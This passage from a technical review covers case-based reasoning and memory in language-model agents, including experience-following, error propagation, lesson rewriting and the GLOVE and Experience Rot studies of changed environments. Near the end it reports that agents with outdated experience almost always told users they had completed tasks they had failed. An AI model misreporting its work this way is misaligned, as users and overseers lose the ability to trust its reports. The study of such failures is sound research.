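An agent can detect other changes only after it acts. The landlord's outdated rent seems to work because the flat lets quickly. If he had recorded that each advertisement usually brings five inquiries in the first week, he would know from getting 30 that he had asked too little. The changes an agent can notice after acting therefore depend on the expectations it stored beforehand.

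Goal-driven autonomy is a general design for agents that use such expectations. According to *Learning from Demonstration for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, the agent monitors its expectations as it carries out a plan, detects discrepancies, explains them, and formulates a new goal when the plan fails, whereas an agent that only replans would look for another way to reach the old goal. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) presented the framework with an agent called ARTUE. They tested ARTUE in a Navy training simulation and found that it performed well and that each of its components was necessary.

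ARTUE planned with hierarchies of tasks, but researchers also began to use cases in the framework that year. In a game with several agents, a case-based version outperformed both a rule-based version and an agent that could only replan. Its designers still had to supply a lot of knowledge, including what counts as a discrepancy and how to resolve it. In *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha introduced LGDA, which learns this knowledge as cases by combining case-based reasoning with reinforcement learning, a method of learning from rewards. They report that, on tasks from a complex video game, LGDA significantly outperformed versions with parts removed.

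*Case-Based Learning in Goal-Driven Autonomy Agents for Real-Time Strategy Combat Tasks* explains that LGDA builds two case bases, one for the situation to expect as a plan proceeds and one for the goal to pursue next after a particular discrepancy. The agent plays Wargus, a strategy game in which knights easily defeat archers and footmen can defeat knights. Suppose it sends knights against archers, expecting to win, and loses them to footmen it had not accounted for. It then uses the discrepancy to retrieve a stored case in which the next goal was, say, to eliminate the footmen.

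The discrepancy is harder to recognise because the damage from each attack in Wargus is partly random. Suppose the agent sends ten knights into a fight in which each normally has a 20 per cent chance of dying, independently of the others. If it treats four or more losses as a discrepancy, it will raise a false alarm in about one ordinary fight in eight. If it waits for six, it will raise one in fewer than one ordinary fight in 150, but by then it has lost most of its knights.

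Whether an agent notices that no past case fits also depends on what it records about the game. In *Case-Based Goal Selection Inspired by IBM's Watson*, Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila point out that earlier goal-driven agents for strategy games had to use very compact descriptions of the game. Their own agent ranks possible goals with many separate scoring methods, as IBM's quiz-playing program ranked possible answers, which lets it use all the information in the game state. An agent whose description leaves out the footmen, like the landlord who left out the view, can't notice when a new case differs from past ones in that respect.

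Weber, Mateas and Jhala (2010), in *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft*, argue that agents need to reason about their goals because players invent strategies that no developer anticipated. Their agent won 73 per cent of its games against StarCraft's built-in computer opponent and outranked 48 per cent of the human players on a competitive server. It used a reactive planner, so its results support the general design of goal-driven autonomy more than the use of cases.

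Some experiments deliberately introduced unfamiliar opponents. One case-based agent learned to choose tactics in Wargus against an opponent drawn at random for each game, and its performance improved quickly with training. Another, which learned by watching other players, won against opponents it had not trained on. These results are encouraging for transfer, but a win does not show that the agent noticed the opponent was unfamiliar, since its usual tactics may have worked anyway. A direct test of noticing would change the game at a known moment, then measure how long the agent took to react and how often it reacted when nothing had changed.

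### What to do next

When a system has reason to doubt its nearest case, the simplest response is to ask someone. JULIA could ask its user whether any guests disliked spicy food, and the landlord can pay his valuer. If he files the answer, he also gains a case for later use in an area where he had none. But asking works only if somebody knows the answer, and a valuer who relies on the same old records would repeat the error.

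Abstaining is safe when the question can wait or go to someone else. A robot approaching a wall can't decline to steer, so it needs a default action, such as stopping, that is acceptable in unfamiliar surroundings.

The landlord could also experiment. Suppose he advertises the 150-square-metre flat at 3,000 a month and lowers the price by 100 each week until it lets at 2,400, the right rent. The flat stands empty for six weeks, which costs him about 3,300. If he had copied the old rent of 1,600, the flat would have let at once, but he would have lost 800 a month and learned only that the right rent was at least 1,600. He recovers the 3,300 if the tenant stays a little over four months. Experimenting is rarely acceptable where a wrong guess could injure someone, as in radiation treatment.

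The remaining option is to reason from general knowledge, as CHEF did when it used causal rules to explain the soggy broccoli. *Experience, Introspection, and Expertise* cites research that found expert mechanics use both memories of specific faults and abstract models of how a car works. It also reports that CASEY, a case-based diagnostic program, ran two to three orders of magnitude faster than the rule-based system its designer started from. False alarms can therefore slow a system considerably. If general reasoning takes 100 times as long as reusing a case, a system that falls back on it for only one problem in 100 roughly doubles its average time.

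General knowledge can also go out of date. After rents rise by a quarter, a rule that estimates rent at 20 per square metre is wrong for every flat.

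## Language-model agents given tasks unlike their stored episodes

CHEF's general knowledge covered only cooking. A language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text, can attempt almost any problem described in words. Many agents built on such models also have an episode memory, a store of past observations, actions and outcomes from which they retrieve episodes to guide new decisions. On an unfamiliar task, the retrieved episodes can lead to a worse result than the model would have reached alone.

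### The case-based cycle in an agent's memory

Suppose someone asks an agent in a simulated house to heat an egg and put it on the table. An encoder network converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The agent compares this embedding with those of its stored tasks, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It copies the closest episodes, perhaps one in which it heated a tomato, into the model's prompt. The model then chooses its actions, the simulator returns their effects, and the agent stores the new episode.

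*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) calls these steps search, synthesis and evolve, which correspond closely to retrieve, reuse and retain. Revision happens mostly during the task, as the model reacts to the simulator's reports. DS-Agent, a 2024 program for data-science tasks, used the case-based cycle explicitly. It retrieved human experts' solutions to past competitions and revised its own plans after running them.

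Language-model agents least resemble older case-based reasoning systems in how they adapt past episodes. The model adapts an episode based on its training, without explicit rules like those the case difference heuristic extracts, so nobody can check in advance which differences it can handle. The similarity measure is also less specific to the task. A general-purpose encoder scores closeness of meaning, so it may rate "heat the egg" and "cool the egg" as similar although they need different appliances. As in older systems, a search for the five closest episodes returns five even if none is relevant.

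The model can also solve many tasks with an empty memory, whereas a pure case-based program can't solve any without a stored case. When the model does have a relevant episode, it may rightly or wrongly rely on its general knowledge instead, or it may apply an episode that doesn't fit. Researchers can measure the net effect of the memory by comparing the agent's performance on the same tasks with and without it.

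### How closely agents follow retrieved episodes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, started with 100 stored episodes, worked through 2,392 tasks and retrieved four episodes at a time. AgentDriver, which predicts a car's path, started with 180 episodes, had 2,000 tasks and retrieved only the closest episode. CIC-IoT Agent, which identifies attacks in network traffic from internet-connected devices, started with 100 episodes, had 1,200 tasks and retrieved three episodes at a time.

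For each task, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar the task was to the retrieved tasks and how similar the agent's output was to the retrieved outputs. For EHRAgent, they measured output similarity with software that detects plagiarised code. As the memory grew, the agents found closer matches and their outputs became more like the retrieved ones, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. They found the same pattern when they ran AgentDriver with the stronger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

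This correlation does not prove that the agents were copying, because similar questions often have similar right answers. A second, more convincing experiment kept AgentDriver's retrieved episodes the same but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The agent's performance differed from the start, so the stored outputs must have affected what it did.

Copying is harmful when the stored output is wrong. The agent repeats the error and stores the result, and may retrieve either the original or the copy in a later task. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. When AgentDriver stored every episode, it fell further and further behind the version with corrected examples. The landlord has a similar problem if he records the rent he charged as if it were the correct rent.

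One remedy is to check episodes before storing them. In a coarse check, a language model judged the result or, for EHRAgent, only marked the task as finished. In a strict check, the researchers compared the result with the known answer as a substitute for human review.

They also tested two rules for deleting episodes. The first removes episodes the agent has rarely retrieved lately, which for EHRAgent meant no retrievals in a 200-task period. The second removes episodes the agent has used several times with poor results on average. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

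| Memory rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the initial episodes | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store what passes the coarse check | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Store what passes the strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict check, delete rarely used episodes | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Strict check, delete episodes with poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
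| Strict check, both kinds of deletion | 42.9 | 49.8 | 63.5 |

All three agents did worse when they stored every episode than when they added none, though the difference was small for network attacks. With the strict check, using both deletion rules left EHRAgent with 248 episodes instead of 1,012 and slightly improved its accuracy. The paper's formula for combining the rules would delete an episode only if it failed both tests. But the combination left fewer episodes than either rule alone, so the experiments evidently deleted episodes that failed either test.

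Deleting episodes with poor results resembles the way IB3 drops stored examples with poor records, and it depends just as much on reliable feedback. With the coarse check, deleting episodes reduced accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent.

Xiong and colleagues report an average gain of 10 percentage points over storing everything, but do not show how they calculated it. In their results, selective storage with both kinds of deletion gained an average of about 17 points with the strict check and between 4 and 5 with the coarse one, so most of the benefit depends on knowing whether the agent was right.

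The second deletion rule also addresses what Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay, in which a stored episode closely matches a new task but the agent's output is still very different from the stored one. They suggest that the model then has to rely more on its own reasoning. In EHRAgent, the episodes that this rule deleted had matched new tasks about as well as the others, but their stored outputs had been much less similar to the agent's new outputs. Episodes with closely matching descriptions can therefore be poor guides, as they were for Déjà Vu.

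### A change in the order of tasks

To simulate a shift in the task distribution, Xiong and colleagues sorted the tasks for EHRAgent and AgentDriver into three groups of similar tasks and presented one group after another. For comparison, they ran each agent on the unsorted sequence with strict checking and both deletion rules. Performance on the sorted tasks was generally close to performance in the comparison run, and AgentDriver with strict checking and no deletion exceeded it. In EHRAgent, deleting only episodes with poor results worked worse than using both deletion rules.

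This was a fairly mild test, because once the agent had solved a few tasks from a new group, it had close matches for the rest. No group came back later, so the test could not show whether the agent had deleted episodes that it would need again. The right answers also stayed the same, so the test did not cover memories that a changed environment has made false, which a method called GLOVE deals with.

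Wei and colleagues instead changed the order of task difficulty. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and ScienceWorld, which simulates elementary science experiments. Their simplest methods either use recent episodes (ExpRecent) or retrieve similar ones (ExpRAG). Their most elaborate, ReMem, also lets the model reorganise and discard parts of its memory while working on a task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

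| Method | ALFWorld, easy tasks first | ALFWorld, hard tasks first | ScienceWorld, easy tasks first | ScienceWorld, hard tasks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRecent | 66 | 72 | 48 | 47 |
| ExpRAG | 77 | 87 | 37 | 51 |
| ReMem | 91 | 94 | 63 | 68 |

A simpler baseline solved 50 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks and 32 per cent of the ScienceWorld tasks. The paper does not state which model was used in this comparison, but the baseline scores match those reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet elsewhere in the paper.

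Starting with hard tasks gave better results in five of the six comparisons. Wei and colleagues suggest that successes on harder tasks transfer better. This is plausible, since an episode of washing an apple and putting it on a table includes every step needed to put an apple on a table, but not vice versa. But the hard and easy tasks came from the same environments, so the agents did not have to learn new actions.

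Memory also helped more on datasets whose tasks were similar to each other. Wei and colleagues measured similarity by the average distance between each task's embedding and the centre of its dataset, which is related to problem-distribution regularity. Similarity correlated with the gain from ReMem at 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, ReMem raised success on ALFWorld from 50 to 92 per cent, but on a set of varied competition mathematics problems it scored 13 per cent, the same as with no memory. These correlations come from a small number of datasets, and the two with especially similar tasks, ALFWorld and a set of planning problems, also require many steps, so memory may have helped more there because the tasks were longer.

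The results also support Xiong and colleagues' warning about bad episodes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ExpRAG's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 59 per cent in the main tests to 25 per cent when its memory held failed episodes as well as successful ones. ReMem's fell only from 66 to 57 per cent.

### What happens when agents rewrite their lessons

An episode about heating a tomato contains many details that don't matter for heating an egg. In many agents, the model therefore extracts general lessons from episodes, such as "pick the object up before heating it". A lesson should apply to more tasks than the episode it came from, provided the model keeps the conditions under which it holds.

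*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) reported that repeated rewriting can ruin the lessons a language model keeps in memory. The study used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 puzzles without any memory. The researchers then took it through the same puzzles repeatedly, showing it the correct solutions and having it update its lessons after each puzzle. Its accuracy on those 19 puzzles fell to about 54 per cent. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19.

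Some decline would be unsurprising, because the puzzles were chosen from those the model had already solved, and it may have solved some by luck. But luck can't explain why the result depended on how the model wrote its lessons. On a broader set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one pass of updates and 38.5 per cent after ten passes.

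Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons.

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Can rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2 |
| Adds lessons and can see earlier ones | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes lessons but cannot edit them | 64.0 |
| Adds lessons without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Keeps the raw episodes and writes no lessons | 76.6 |

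Preventing rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons as well gained another 20. This suggests that rewriting was not the most damaging single step, although they say it was. Mistakes in old lessons seem to have done much of their harm by influencing the new ones. Even the best way of writing lessons did worse than keeping the episodes.

The model sometimes combined episodes from different kinds of task, or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. These errors would matter particularly when tasks change. In ALFWorld, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere interfered with tasks that also required cleaning it. When the model saw only one family of puzzles, its lessons still worked on exact repetitions but failed on simple variations.

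Stronger models had a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their own memory, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete entries. The table shows their accuracy on ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

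All four models improved at first and then declined. The best result is partly luck because it was selected afterwards, so the drop from it probably overstates the decline. However, two models finished 10 points below their scores without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above its own.

These results make raw episodes the safer default. In a separate test, an agent that could either keep episodes or turn them into lessons mostly kept them. It was about twice as accurate as an agent that had to turn everything into lessons, and no more accurate than one that could not write lessons. But raw episodes are not always best. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 68 per cent without memory, 66 per cent with all the raw episodes and 74 per cent with lessons from one of the methods tested. Zhang and colleagues also accept that an agent cannot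 keep adding episodes for ever and will eventually need some form of abstraction.

### Errors that survive deletion

An agent can also relearn a faulty lesson after it has been deleted. Suppose an agent has learned to look for the microwave in the cupboards. Its episodes will then show it searching cupboards, and if a maintainer deletes the lesson but keeps the episodes, the model may derive the lesson from them again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (October 2026).

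Wang and colleagues' evidence for this is limited. They flagged a lesson as harmful if success was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of their six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged when they came from episodes where the agent had seen a flagged lesson. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain lessons mainly on difficult tasks, which would produce the same pattern even if the lessons did no harm. Wang and colleagues call the finding an association and say it does not establish a cause.

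There is better evidence for the proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence. The agent stores raw episodes and their outcomes. When a new task arrives, it retrieves episodes and either uses them directly or writes temporary advice based on them. It can draw on successful episodes for actions to imitate or a broader strategy, or on failures for mistakes to avoid. It chooses among these options based on what worked on similar tasks, or on overall results if even the closest recorded tasks are too unlike the new one. After the task, it discards any advice and stores the new episode.

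Wang and colleagues tested three openly available models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B, on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and the online-shopping simulation WebShop. After ten rounds of learning, Anti-Persistence solved an average of 59.9 per cent of new tasks. Agents that stored only episodes solved 53.5 per cent, those that stored only lessons 49.0 per cent, and those that stored both 49.3 per cent.

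In a more direct comparison, agents wrote advice in the same way but either discarded it or kept it for later tasks. Agents that discarded it did better in all four settings. The difference was largest for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, where the success rate was 54.7 per cent when the agent discarded its advice, 26.7 per cent when it kept the advice, and 29.3 per cent with no memory at all. For Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld, the difference was much smaller, with rates of 96.0 per cent when it discarded advice and 92.7 per cent when it kept it.

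Temporary advice does not break the cycle completely, because an episode still records any mistakes the advice caused. The new tasks belonged to the same families as the training tasks, so the experiment did not test how well temporary advice works in an unfamiliar environment.

### Unfamiliar tasks and environments

The advantage of raw episodes may shrink or disappear when the environment is new. An episode from a simulated kitchen contains commands that don't work on a shopping website, but a lesson such as "check that you have the required item before continuing" could apply to both.

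*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes a memory that combines stored episodes with lessons drawn from them. A language model groups episodes that follow similar sequences of steps, even if they come from different environments, and extracts lessons from each group. For a new task, the agent retrieves similar episodes from the same environment, along with the lessons from their groups.

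Qiu and colleagues tested LifeMem on ten collections of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B. On tasks like those in memory, episodes helped more than lessons. GPT-4o-mini's average score was 28.8 without memory, 37.6 with lessons, 42.8 with episodes and 44.1 with both.

They then tested agents on two unfamiliar kinds of task. Agents that had used Wikipedia to answer questions now had to use it to check factual claims, and agents that had learned from requests to a retailer had to handle requests from airline customers. Synapse, an earlier method, retrieves only episodes. The table gives scores in per cent.

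| Memory | Fact-checking, GPT-4o-mini | Fact-checking, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Airline, GPT-4o-mini | Airline, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 39 | 32 | 38 |
| Synapse | 38 | 43 | 26 | 40 |
| LifeMem, lessons only | 47 | 43 | 38 | 42 |
| LifeMem, lessons and episodes | 49 | 46 | 38 | 44 |

On average, Synapse made almost no difference, while LifeMem's lessons alone added about 5 points. Adding episodes to the lessons gave at most 3 more points. This is the best evidence among these studies that lessons can help where episodes do not. But the differences are small, and Synapse and LifeMem differ in more than the form of their memory. The airline result is less certain because Qiu and colleagues list airline tasks among their training data but describe them as unseen in this test.

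Familiar tasks were also easier to learn when similar ones arrived together. With GPT-4o-mini, LifeMem's average score was 44.1 when tasks came in related groups and 39.6 when they came in random order. Waiting to add new episodes to memory until the agent had five of the same kind raised the random-order score to 41.6. A system can therefore recover part of the benefit of a regular task sequence by changing when it updates its memory.

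Lessons from several agents can also show which advice depends on a particular place. In *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), each agent keeps its detailed experience in a local memory and contributes more general procedures to a shared one. For example, a kettle's location stays in the local memory, while the procedure of filling the kettle before heating it can be shared.

MemCo shares a procedure only after enough episodes support it. It calculates a cautious lower estimate of the procedure's success rate, using a statistical bound that allows for small samples. If all s relevant episodes support the procedure, the estimate is

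s / (s + z²)

where z is about 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. Five successes out of five therefore give an estimate of about 0.65, and 50 out of 50 give about 0.95. This guards against drawing a general lesson from a few lucky episodes. It can't show that a procedure will work in a new environment, because all the evidence comes from environments that the agents have already visited. MemCo therefore also checks a procedure's conditions against the agent's current situation and available actions before using it.

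Liao and colleagues report that MemCo improved success and reduced repeated exploration compared with separate memories and earlier shared ones. Their tests included ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B, in both familiar and new room layouts. A new layout is a fairly small change, since the household tasks and available actions stay the same. It resembles the unfamiliar terrain that Ram and Santamaria's robots had to cross.

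The case for raw episodes is therefore strongest when new tasks resemble old ones, and lessons seem to become more useful as the environment changes. It makes sense for an agent that uses lessons to keep the episodes too, because the model can return to them to correct a lesson or derive a different one for the new task. Anti-Persistence does this for every task, but its tests covered only familiar environments.

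It is less clear how far these results apply to stronger models. Zhang and colleagues tested more capable models than the LifeMem study did, but they used puzzles and did not move the models to a new environment. Stronger models may gain less from memory. LifeMem raised GPT-4o-mini's average score by about 15 points but raised DeepSeek-V3.2's, which was higher without memory than GPT-4o-mini's, by only 7. In Zhang and colleagues' test, memory raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 2 points at best and later left it 10 points below its score without memory. A stronger model might better recognise when an episode does not apply, but neither study measured this directly.

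## Language-model agents whose environment changes

An agent can also fail at a task it has solved many times, because an action it remembers now has a different result. The stored episode matches the task closely, and agents tend to copy the outputs of closely matching episodes, so a good match can make the mistake more likely.

### How GLOVE tests a memory

In *GLOVE*, Yin and Du (2026) describe a module called the Global Verifier that works with an agent's existing memory. Each stored record has the form (s, a, s′), for a situation, an action and its outcome. In the current environment, action a in situation s leads to outcome s′ with probability Q(s′ | s, a). The agent can't observe Q directly, but its records give an estimate based on how often each outcome followed the same action in matching situations. Memory-environment misalignment is the discrepancy between that estimate and Q.

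GLOVE detects and corrects misalignment in three steps:

1. After each action, it finds the stored records of that action in matching situations and calculates what share of them had the new outcome. If the share is below a threshold, the outcome counts as surprising.
2. If the same action has surprising outcomes in the same situation a set number of times in a row, GLOVE repeats the action to collect fresh outcomes.
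3. It deletes the old matching records and stores the fresh outcomes instead.

Suppose a robot has ten records of pushing a door, and the door opened every time. If the door now stays shut, none of the records show that outcome. After, say, three such outcomes in a row, GLOVE has the robot push the door a few more times and replaces the ten records with the new results, without needing anyone to point out which records are wrong.

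The test detects only outcomes that used to be rare. Suppose the door had stuck in one of the ten records and the threshold is 5 per cent. If somebody then locks the door permanently, every push fails, but GLOVE never counts this as surprising because failed pushes made up 10 per cent of the records. Yin and Du do not discuss this limitation, but it follows from the formula.

They do calculate how many repetitions would give a reliable new estimate. If an action has K possible outcomes, the number of repetitions α should satisfy

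α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / e²

Here e is the largest acceptable error, summed over all outcomes, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For a door that either opens or stays shut, an e of 0.2 means each probability is within 10 percentage points of the truth. With δ at 0.05, the formula gives 2(1.386 + 2.996)/0.04, or about 219.1, so the robot would have to push the door 220 times in the worst case. If the action always has the same outcome, one repetition is enough.

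### Three environments with visible changes

Yin and Du tested GLOVE in three small simulated environments. In the WebShop shopping simulation, clicking "Buy Now" opens an advertisement page where only one of several buttons completes the purchase, and each change makes a different button the right one. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, and each change moves the holes. In MountainCar, the agent drives a car that must build momentum to climb a hill, and each change weakens the engine.

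The agent built up its memory in the original environment and then continued as the environment changed twice. The table gives the percentage of successful rounds with GPT-4o before the changes, after the first and after the second. Each stage had 20 rounds, so one round is worth 5 percentage points. MemoryBank is an earlier method that gradually reduces the weight of old records.

| Memory | WebShop | FrozenLake | MountainCar |
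|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 85, 75, 55 |
| Plain retrieval | 85, 0, 0 | 85, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 90 |
| Plain retrieval with GLOVE | 85, 85, 95 | 80, 75, 80 | 100, 100, 100 |
| MemoryBank | 85, 20, 20 | 80, 0, 45 | 95, 100, 100 |
| MemoryBank with GLOVE | 100, 90, 85 | 80, 70, 65 | 95, 100, 100 |

With plain retrieval, success on WebShop and FrozenLake fell from 85 per cent to zero after the environment changed. More detailed memories did not prevent this. When the agent could see a complete successful purchase at every step, it completed 95 per cent of purchases in the original shop and none after either change. Performance on MountainCar barely declined, presumably because the remembered way of driving still worked with a weaker engine.

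Agents without memory also failed almost every round in the changed versions of WebShop and FrozenLake, so in these tests outdated records removed the benefit of memory but did little further harm.

### A change that only the score reveals

In another test, Yin and Du changed the meaning of "warm colour" in WebShop from yellow to red. The instructions and web pages stayed the same, so the agent could learn of the change only from its score.

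GPT-4o with plain retrieval scored 100 before this change and 75 after it. Without memory, it scored 87.5 after the change, so retrieval lowered its score. Adding GLOVE raised the score after the change to 93.8. Plain retrieval also scored lower than no memory with four of the six other models. It scored the same with Qwen3-30B and much higher with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that did poorly without memory.

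GLOVE can respond to a hidden change because it treats the score as part of the outcome. Yin and Du acknowledge that no method that learns from experience can detect a change that affects neither the visible outcome nor any feedback. Similarly, the landlord whose underpriced flat lets at once may not learn that the rent was too low.

The results also depend on the model and the type of memory. GPT-4o's score stayed at 75 when Yin and Du added GLOVE to a memory that summarises its records. In a version of FrozenLake where two goals swapped values, GLOVE raised GPT-4o's score with plain retrieval from 50 to 97.5. With Qwen3-30B, it added 2.5 points with one type of memory and nothing with the other three.

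### The self-confirming deadlock

If an outdated record leads the agent to expect success from an action that no longer works, the agent tries it, fails and gets evidence against the record. But if the record leads the agent to expect failure from an action that would now work, the agent avoids it and gets no new evidence, so the record stays in memory. Yin and Du call the second case a self-confirming exploration deadlock.

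In a FrozenLake test using Qwen3-30B, GLOVE was compared with six simpler rules for updating memory. After the first change, moving down from a certain square led into a hole. After the second, the same move was safe, but an agent that stored only the latest outcome of each move still had the hole on record. It never moved down in 381 actions and completed none of the 20 rounds.

The table gives the number of successful rounds out of 20 after each change. The last column comes from a separate comparison in which every method had 310 moves after the first change. GLOVE used 30 of these to test its records, while the other methods could use all 310 for the task.

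| What the method does | After first change | After second change | Successes in 310 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and replaces records (GLOVE) | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Keeps the latest outcome of each move | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Keeps the last three outcomes | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Uses the last five outcomes | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Gives recent outcomes more weight | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Resets a move's record when its outcomes change | 14 | 0 | 14 |
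| Clears the whole memory every 30 moves | 5 | 7 | 18 |

Five of the simpler rules failed completely after the second change because they update the record of a move only when the agent makes that move. A window of the last five outcomes, for example, keeps a warning indefinitely if the agent stops making the move. Clearing the whole memory removes the warning but also the records that are still right, which probably explains why this rule did worst after the first change.

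The same problem limits the selective forgetting used in classifiers that store examples. If someone labels an email correctly, a spam filter can learn from that label whatever it predicted, but an agent usually sees only the outcome of the action it chose.

It is not entirely clear how GLOVE escapes the deadlock. Yin and Du write that it targets records it suspects are out of date, even if the agent avoids the recorded action. But the algorithm they print checks only actions the agent has just taken, which would not include the move down. Their account of the version with two goals suggests a partial explanation. Once GLOVE had corrected the recorded value of the agent's preferred goal, the agent could expect only half the full score from either known route, so it began to explore again and found the better goal. Correcting a record that is too favorable may therefore lead an agent to retest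 one that is too unfavorable, but it might not if another known option still looks good.

The improvement was repeatable. In ten paired runs, adding GLOVE raised success after the second change from zero to 75 per cent with plain retrieval and from 18.5 to 75 per cent with MemoryBank. However, all ten runs with GLOVE used the same fixed maps and had exactly 15 successes in 20 rounds, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform elsewhere. Yin and Du did not repeat their other comparisons in this way, and all the results come from their own tests of their method.

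Agents may be particularly prone to this deadlock. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared people and language-model agents in unfamiliar games and found that agents more often reuse what has worked before, while people try more varied strategies. It suggests that agents should sometimes test new strategies even when their current one scores well.

### The cost and risk of testing by acting

Testing a warning is worthwhile only if the agent will use the answer. Suppose a delivery robot remembers that a corridor is blocked. The detour adds 5 minutes to each trip, and checking a corridor that is still blocked wastes 10 minutes. If the robot has 20 trips left, a clear corridor would save it 100 minutes, so it should check when the chance that the corridor has reopened is above 10/(100 + 10), or about 9 per cent. If it has only one trip left, the chance has to be above 67 per cent. If the hazard is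 instead a staircase, and a fall would do damage equivalent to 10,000 minutes of work, then even with 20 trips left the robot should test it only when the chance that the stairs are safe is above 99 per cent.

In one of Yin and Du's tests on WebShop, adding GLOVE to MemoryBank made little difference to the number of interactions until the shop changed. GLOVE then raised the number from 128 to 254 after the first change, and from 136 to 419, about triple, after the second. Of the 254 interactions, 86 were repetitions to test a record, as were 151 of the 419.

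The amount of testing also depends on how the agent describes its situation. GLOVE used 38.8 testing steps per round when Yin and Du left all product attributes, such as colour and size, out of the descriptions it compares. Including some attributes reduced this to 1.5 steps and raised the average reward from 0.41 to 0.68. Without the attributes, different products probably looked like the same situation, so ordinary differences between them appeared to be changes in the environment.

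Tests can also harm the performance of an agent that is already coping well. With Grok-3 and one type of memory, the success rate after the first change in FrozenLake was 95 per cent without GLOVE and 70 per cent with it. Yin and Du explain that the change was mild enough for strong models to handle without help.

Repeating an action may be impossible or dangerous. For example, an agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account should not send it again to check. For such cases, GLOVE has a slower mode that stops retrieving the contradicted record and waits for evidence from later tasks or safe checks. In FrozenLake, an agent using this mode took until round 32 to recover from the first change and until round 54 to recover from the second, compared with rounds 26 and 45 when it could repeat actions.

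Yin and Du also tried the slower mode on a real robot searching for a blue block in a cardboard maze. After they swapped the blue and green blocks, a robot with a fixed memory kept returning to the blue block's old location. With GLOVE, the robot noticed the green block there, updated its memory and found the blue one. A wrong guess in this maze led only to a short journey, and the robot already had a map, so the test provides little evidence about settings where errors have serious consequences.

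### Tools that change without an error message

Software often gives no obvious sign that it has changed. For *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's participant field was named "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. If an agent used the wrong name, the calendar accepted the request, ignored the field and stored an event with no participants. It returned the same reply as it did for a correct request.

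GLOVE would not count this reply as surprising, so it would also have to check the stored event. Repeating the request would only create more events without participants.

Xu and colleagues gave six models one task and then a similar one, with or without a change of version in between. In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, for instance that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not which end is highest. Agents with no earlier task succeeded 63 per cent of the time, because their default assumption was often right. Agents with experience of the current version always succeeded, while those with experience of the other version succeeded 23 per cent of the time. The study supports the claim that outdated experience can be worse than none more strongly than the WebShop result does, because it covers six models and four kinds of change and uses matched tasks.

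Even with complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the kind of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49 per cent. Some used the old field even though the tool definition they were given listed the new one. Agents with earlier experience, valid or outdated, searched the documentation before acting in at most 6 per cent of runs. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation and outdated experience, the agent told the user that it had done the task.

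With outdated experience, agents succeeded less often the more earlier tasks they had done, falling from 46 per cent after one task to 33 per cent after three and 26 per cent after ten. Outdated experience reduced success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, but by only 20 to 30 points when the agent had stored it as notes or a reusable script.

Xu and colleagues then tried several remedies. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for agents with outdated experience.

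| Addition to the new task | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 23 |
| An instruction to read the documentation | 99 | 25 |
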